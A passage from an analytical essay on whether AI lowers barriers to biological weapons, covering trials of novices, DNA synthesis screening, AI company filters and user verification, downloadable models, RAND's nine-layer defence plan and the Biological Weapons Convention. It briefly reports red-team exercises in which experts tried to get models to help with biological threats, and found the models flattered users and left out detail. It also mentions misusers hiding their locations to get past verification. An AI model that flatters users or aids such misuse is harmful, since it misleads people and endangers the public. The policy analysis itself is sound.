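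They point out that many people have the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year, including some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering biological systems. These figures show that the skills are easy to teach, but most of those students had teachers and a proper laboratory. The Active Site trial is better evidence that people can learn alone, since many volunteers without AI managed the cell task.

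The more important disagreement is about whether an attacker needs expert judgement. Jia and colleagues say that some dangerous outcomes don't require it. If they are right, the need for expert judgement, the hardest kind of tacit knowledge to acquire, offers less protection than the history of ambitious weapons programmes suggests. The disagreement is hard to settle in public because a convincing demonstration would be dangerous to publish.

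### Could AI replace the missing colleague?

AI might lower the barrier by coaching a beginner, interpreting results, or directing a laboratory where other people or robots do the work. The public evidence is strongest for coaching.

Götting was shocked when OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on questions meant to test hands-on knowledge. He came to suspect that people call such knowledge tacit partly because they need years of experience to connect and remember so many separate facts. A model can retain them without that experience. If he is right, some tacit knowledge is ordinary information scattered across thousands of documents and conversations, and a chatbot can put it into words when a beginner needs it.

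In early 2026, Transformer reported on exercises in which experts tried to get Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to help with biological threats. It found that the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, because the models flattered the user, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgement. This supports Lentzos's view that AI amplifies expertise. Later models may well have fewer of these faults, though, because they lie in the advice rather than in the user's practical skill.

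The evidence on interpreting results comes mostly from work done on computers. Users of specialist biological software must choose the right tool, prepare the data and make sense of the output. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says AI agents may substantially reduce these difficulties at every stage. The paper adds that AI can do this without advancing biology, by making existing capabilities easier to use. However, the Forum describes its findings as preliminary, and someone who can run the software can't necessarily make what it designs. The University of Cambridge notes that weapons developers can't avoid repeated testing in the real world.

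Automation could in principle matter more, because it would remove the need for manual skill. In a cloud laboratory, robots carry out experiments that customers request over the internet. A contract laboratory has human staff who do the work for a fee. An AI system could help a customer decide what to request and understand the results.

Transformer reports that cloud laboratories are starting to reduce the need for hands-on knowledge, but that many bioengineering tasks are still too complex to automate fully. An attacker who outsources work needs less skill, but has to hide its purpose from laboratory staff, who may ask what it is for. How much protection this provides depends on how good the laboratory's checks are.

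Nobody appears to have published a trial in which untrained people used AI to run experiments through an automated or contract laboratory. The prediction that automation will let beginners skip the practical work is reasonable but so far has little direct evidence.

### Scientists who think present measures are enough

MIT Technology Review reported in September 2026 that quite a few scientists were content with current measures. The magazine itself, however, described the controls as an imperfect game of cat and mouse and said that stronger preparations were urgent.

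The scientists have good reasons for their confidence. Jetelina, who doesn't go as far as they do, wrote the same month that growing, modifying and handling dangerous organisms will remain physical work for the foreseeable future. In her view, the activity that Anthropic had just disclosed was "sped-up knowledge" and did nothing to remove the need for that work. She adds that biology also imposes a limit, because viruses tend to be very deadly or very contagious but not both. The tendency has exceptions and has little bearing on attacks with toxins or diseases that don't spread, but it makes the worst scenarios harder to bring about.

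Researchers had reached a similar view of earlier systems. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded from the published literature that the chatbots and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. It also called for more rigorous studies, since little had been measured.

Critics reply that some of the controls are weaker than they sound. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities have warned that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments, which the researchers say other parts of the life sciences wouldn't tolerate. The Belfer Center adds that AI companies' safety policies follow no common standard and are vulnerable to competitive pressure. It also says health authorities often notice an outbreak only after it has begun to spread.

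These criticisms are stronger against the controls than against the physical barriers. A company can quickly drop a safety policy, but that wouldn't make laboratory work easy. Someone could therefore accept everything the critics say about regulation and still think a beginner would almost certainly fail.

The other reply concerns timing. Scientists who say that today's barriers are adequate for today's models can still agree with Guerra, who wants more defences built before the danger is proven, and with McCallum's "not yet". Their views conflict only if the scientists also expect the barriers to hold against the models of the next few years, and neither laboratory experience nor history is a very good guide to that.

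### Too few cases to settle it

Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Computer security researchers can compare huge numbers of successful and failed attacks to see what stops people. With so few biological attacks, she said, it is very hard to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else.

A few failed attempts to make a biological weapon are weak evidence that later attempts would fail. If three well-funded groups each had a 50 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, all three would fail one time in eight. If each group's chance were one in five, ten groups in a row would fail about one time in nine. A barrier that stops four groups in five is a real barrier, but few governments would be content to rely on it.

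The known cases are also not a representative sample. A group that fails has reason to keep quiet, and the authorities may keep a disrupted plot secret to protect their sources. Hidden failures would mean that making a weapon is harder than the public record suggests. But if police stopped plots that would otherwise have worked, the record makes it look harder than it is. Nobody outside government can say which effect is larger.

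It isn't always clear what counts as an attempt, either. Bleek notes that Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, although no evidence emerged that he had obtained one. The practical barriers may have stopped him, or he may never have seriously tried because he had other weapons.

Inglesby and the microbiologist David Relman made a related point in an older debate about research on viruses that could cause a pandemic. They called it "grossly irresponsible guesswork" to deny that anyone would ever misuse these viruses, according to *A Beginner's Introduction to AI-Driven Biorisk*. They argued that a technology's clean record doesn't reliably predict its future. This argument works well against the claim that an attack can't happen, but poorly against Lentzos's claim that it would be difficult.

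Neither Aum nor the sender of the 2001 letters had a modern AI system. Aum's failure shows that money and science degrees weren't enough in the early 1990s. To learn whether they would be enough with a good AI adviser, researchers would have to give small teams of trained people harmless projects that take months, let only some teams use AI, and see which teams finish.

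## What should be controlled, and by whom

Nobody has published an experiment like that, so governments have to choose their defences without one. Their choice depends largely on whom they fear. A beginner relies on companies for his AI model and materials, so a government can hope to stop him by controlling both. A state can train its own scientists and run its own models, so the same controls would at most slow it down. A government that mainly fears states has to convince them that an attack would fail or bring retaliation, check whether they are keeping to the treaty, and prepare to protect its population.

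### Government review before release

In 2024 Tom Inglesby and several co-authors proposed that the US federal government review the most concerning biological AI models before release. The timing matters because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Washington has since relied on voluntary cooperation instead. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI when he took office in 2025. In June 2026 he asked technology companies to give the government voluntary access to their models, but did not require them to seek approval, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The Commerce Department also has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Bettelheim and Owens describe as a possible focal point for reviews. But companies can refuse to take part without breaking any federal rule, and asking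 them for access may do little to control biological design tools, many of which come from universities.

Support for compulsory review has grown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in June for mandatory testing by third parties. In the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue for testing before release, monitoring for misuse afterwards and compulsory reporting of incidents.

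Review could delay useful tools and put American developers at a disadvantage to foreign ones. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that regulation has drawbacks, and would limit it to systems above set thresholds of computing power and biological capability. They would also offer tax credits and some protection from lawsuits to developers that submit to independent audits.

That is a reasonable answer on cost, but reviewers also need to know which test result should stop a release, and that is harder to settle. OpenAI admits that it has no such threshold for its own test of simulated laboratory work. Until somebody sets one, a compulsory review might produce a lot of information but few decisions.

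### Checks on synthetic DNA

In synthesis screening, makers of synthetic genetic material check customers' identities and orders. It appeals to people who worry about beginners because it doesn't depend on any AI company's safeguards. Even if a chatbot taught someone everything they needed to know, they might still have to buy materials from a supplier who could refuse.

In October 2024, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. It asks suppliers of synthetic genetic material to verify each customer's identity, find out what the material is for and update these details at least every 18 months. Suppliers should also compare orders with genetic sequences linked to dangerous organisms and toxins, question the customer if they find a match, and report suspicious orders to the Metropolitan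 Police. The guidance also asks manufacturers of benchtop machines, which let laboratories make their own genetic material, to sell them only to legitimate users and build in similar checks.

The guidance is voluntary, but the law already imposes some controls. Anyone who wants to keep or use certain dangerous pathogens, toxins or related genetic material must notify the Home Office first, and can go to prison for up to five years for failing to. A terrorist is unlikely to comply, so a supplier has a much better chance of noticing something wrong, but the guidance only recommends that suppliers check.

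In August 2026 ministers were considering a law, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. One option was to amend existing legislation to require screening. A government spokesperson said that Britain was "not standing still", but the government does not appear to have made screening compulsory by early December.

The United States has gone further, after several changes of direction. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the federal rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a requirement tied to research funding, which a new executive order overrode in 2025. A replacement policy followed on 5 November 2026. Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and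 biological threats. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The screening requirement doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It was prompted by fear of terrorists with no training, who are very unlikely to have federal research grants. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, since many of them serve both federally and privately funded customers, but they don't have to. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier.

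Such a law would have unusually broad support. HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June the heads of the major AI companies backed an open letter calling for compulsory screening. The law would also suit these companies, because it would put the burden on a different industry. But NTI says that major American synthesis companies, which would have to do the screening, have endorsed legislation too. They already compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks.

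The usual objection to screening from smaller firms and laboratories is its cost. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) reply in *Competitive Compliance* that free software has made the checks much cheaper, and they cite a British estimate of about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That estimate must rest partly on a guess about how many attacks screening would prevent, and there have been very few attacks to base the guess on. The claim that screening is cheap is therefore better supported than the estimate of its benefits.

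A more serious objection is that screening won't stop skilled people. Lists of known dangers are less useful against new designs, and states don't need to buy from commercial suppliers. Scientists who commented on the American policy mostly accepted this objection but still supported the policy. According to Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (roughly, "The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder but criticised its vague wording and narrow scope. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening necessary but only one measure among many. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified checks but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part.

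National rules also apply only within the country that makes them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers. That seems plausible for suppliers that want those customers, but the rules would have no effect on the others.

### What AI companies block

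AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add filters that check conversations about biology. They also ban accounts and reserve certain abilities for users whose identity they have verified. These measures are aimed mainly at beginners, who are least likely to have other help.

The safeguards also hinder medical research. In August Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the company doesn't offer protein design for general use in its most capable model, because the same research skills could help someone develop a weapon. Drug researchers without special access therefore can't use that model for some of their work.

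Better filters would help less than expected, because so few people who ask about biology mean harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of a million requests are malicious, and that a filter blocks 90 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the rest. It would block 9 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A company could relax the filter to block fewer legitimate requests, but it would then miss more of the malicious ones.

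A company can avoid this problem by verifying users and lifting the filter for those it trusts. Anthropic argued in September that it would need evidence about users' accounts and institutions, and would have to keep some data to spot misuse. Verification favours scientists at well-known institutions over those at small companies or in poorer countries. It can also fail, because some of the users in Anthropic's five cases were backed by real institutions and hid their locations. It is therefore much better at keeping out a beginner with no laboratory than a scientist working for a hostile government.

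Jason Kaelber doubts that safeguards on chatbots would do much. Kaelber argues that they would probably work better against cyber attacks than biological ones, because the AI tools that matter most for designing biological products are not chatbots. This argument applies more strongly to specialists than to beginners, who may need a chatbot's help to use those tools.

### Models that anyone can download

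None of these safeguards is secure once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that the model needs to run. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can use the model privately, so the developer can't see the requests or ban the user, who may also be able to remove the safeguards.

Restrictions on the best commercial models therefore delay access to their capabilities. If a downloadable model can do the same work a year later, the delay is one year, which is useful only if governments use that year to work on other defences.

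A ban on publishing weights would seriously hinder university scientists, who use downloadable models because they can inspect them, adapt them and run them without sending unpublished results to a company. A ban in one country would also leave models published elsewhere available to everyone.

Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of the problem, would instead restrict some of the data used to train biological design tools. She is particularly concerned about laboratory records that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or how deadly it is. She told Axios that legitimate scientists should get the most dangerous datasets through tiered access. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the restrictions would mostly affect universities and research institutes.

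Guerra admits that restricting biological data could slow research that saves lives. Governments treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produced it, but biologists have generally shared their data because most of it serves medicine. She would therefore restrict only the small part most open to misuse. Even that part may be valuable to vaccine researchers, who need to know what makes a virus dangerous, and data that is already published probably cannot be controlled.

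Restricting data has one advantage over restricting tools. AI agents did well when AISI tested them on rebuilding such tools, so keeping a tool private may not protect it for long. But an agent can't easily recreate years of laboratory measurements.

### Nine layers of defence

On the day of McCallum's speech, ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) described a plan with nine layers of defence from the August RAND report led by Guerra. The layers are meant to manage access to dangerous information, keep materials from attackers, detect signs of misuse and deter people from trying.

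The RAND team sorted possible attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose science is close to America's. They found that the attackers who are easiest to block tend to be the hardest to deter. An extremist who expects to die, or who wants to kill as many people as possible, has little reason to fear punishment, but he needs information and materials from others, who can refuse him. A state can supply itself, but its leaders have more reason to fear punishment because they could lose their country.

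An example with invented numbers shows why a defence that works against one may fail against the other. If each of nine layers independently stops 30 per cent of the attempts that reach it, only about 4 per cent get past all nine. Suppose a state has its own models, data and laboratories, so that five of the layers don't affect it. About 24 per cent of its attempts would get past the remaining four, which is about six times the share. Adding another filter to a commercial chatbot wouldn't reduce the state's success rate, but better deterrence might reduce the threat.

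In practice, the layers are not independent, because an attacker who gets past one is probably better than average at getting past the next. The 4 per cent figure is therefore too optimistic, even if each layer does stop 30 per cent of all attempts.

The layers may also work better if the people running them share what they see. An AI company may notice an odd series of questions and a DNA supplier an odd order, and neither may think it serious enough to report to the police. RAND suggests pooling such signs, which AITAC could do in Britain. But companies would then pass on information about scientists who have done nothing wrong, and many of the alarms would be false.

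The timetable is a bigger weakness. The hardest measures would take more than four years to build, while AI companies release new models every few months. Guerra told Axios that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". That is a reason to start now, but it doesn't guarantee that four years remain. Some measures, such as screening, could begin much sooner.

RAND also studied only events at least about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone who mainly fears a poisoning, or a disease that doesn't spread between people, would want a different balance of measures. For example, deterring a state from starting a pandemic wouldn't necessarily stop it from poisoning an exile.

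### Deterrence and preparation

A threat to retaliate is credible only if the victim can identify the attacker. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to turn an intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering into a permanent service. Such signs would help show that an outbreak was deliberate or came from a laboratory, but not necessarily whose laboratory. The FBI took nearly seven years to name the army scientist it blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, and a government under pressure to retaliate within weeks might accuse the wrong country.

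Deterrence by denial avoids that danger because it works by convincing attackers that they will achieve little. Guerra argues that countries must demonstrate their defences publicly, for instance by containing natural outbreaks quickly wherever they occur. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose monitoring wastewater across the United States, using genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar organisms, and creating an emergency fund that releases money automatically.

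Kaelber reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He expects AI to alter existing viruses, not invent new ones, so he thinks the near-term threat resembles those that public health services already face. He therefore considers the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence, and would add only a few measures specific to AI. If he is wrong and AI does invent new viruses, defences built around known ones would be less useful, though hospitals and early warning would still matter.

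A great advantage of public health defence is that nobody has to settle first whether terrorists or states are the nearer danger. It would also save lives in a natural epidemic. But it starts to work only after people have fallen ill, and vaccines would do little for the victims of a sudden poisoning. Governments also tend to lose interest in paying for preparations once the last epidemic has faded from memory, which is presumably why the Harvard report calls for a dedicated fund.

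Eleven days after McCallum's speech, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promises £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies' share consists largely of computing, credits for using their models, technical support and trusted access, so it may cost them much less than £200 million. The arrangement could also leave a public project dependent on the firms whose products helped create the worry. But scientists working on defence need model abilities that companies withhold from ordinary users, and only the companies can grant access to them. The government plans to run the lab as an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. This structure will protect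 the lab's independence only if the committee is willing to publish results that embarrass the companies.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the obvious treaty for controlling state programmes, but its members have no agreed way to check whether the others comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires regular declarations and lets an international organisation inspect its members' territory. Members of the biological treaty are meant to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many submit none and nobody verifies the rest. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States each have a veto. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack, but this doesn't help find a programme before a weapon is used.

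Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The first point is hard to dismiss, because the treaty's ban depends on purpose, and an inspector who finds a dangerous microbe in a vaccine laboratory may be unable to tell what else the staff intend to do with it.

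Supporters of verification reply that inspections don't have to catch every violation to be useful. A government that expects inspectors must hide equipment, invent explanations and trust more people to keep quiet. This would have been a real burden on the huge Soviet programme, but less so for the smaller teams that Kaelber expects AI to make possible, especially if they did much of their design work on computers. AI may therefore weaken the case for inspections while increasing the need for some kind of check.

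RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* similarly argues that norms such as the Convention predate today's AI and are poorly suited to the problems it raises. The Convention's ban still covers weapons designed with AI, but the means of finding out whether anyone is making them need updating.

A working group of the treaty's members was due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026. Members set it up in 2022 to find ways of strengthening the Convention, and its mandate includes compliance and verification, scientific and technological developments, transparency, and help for countries that suffer an attack. They have also discussed a permanent body to review new science, which could assess AI without carrying out inspections. Members take decisions by consensus, so any of them can block these measures, including the United States and Russia, which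 the United States accuses of running an offensive programme.
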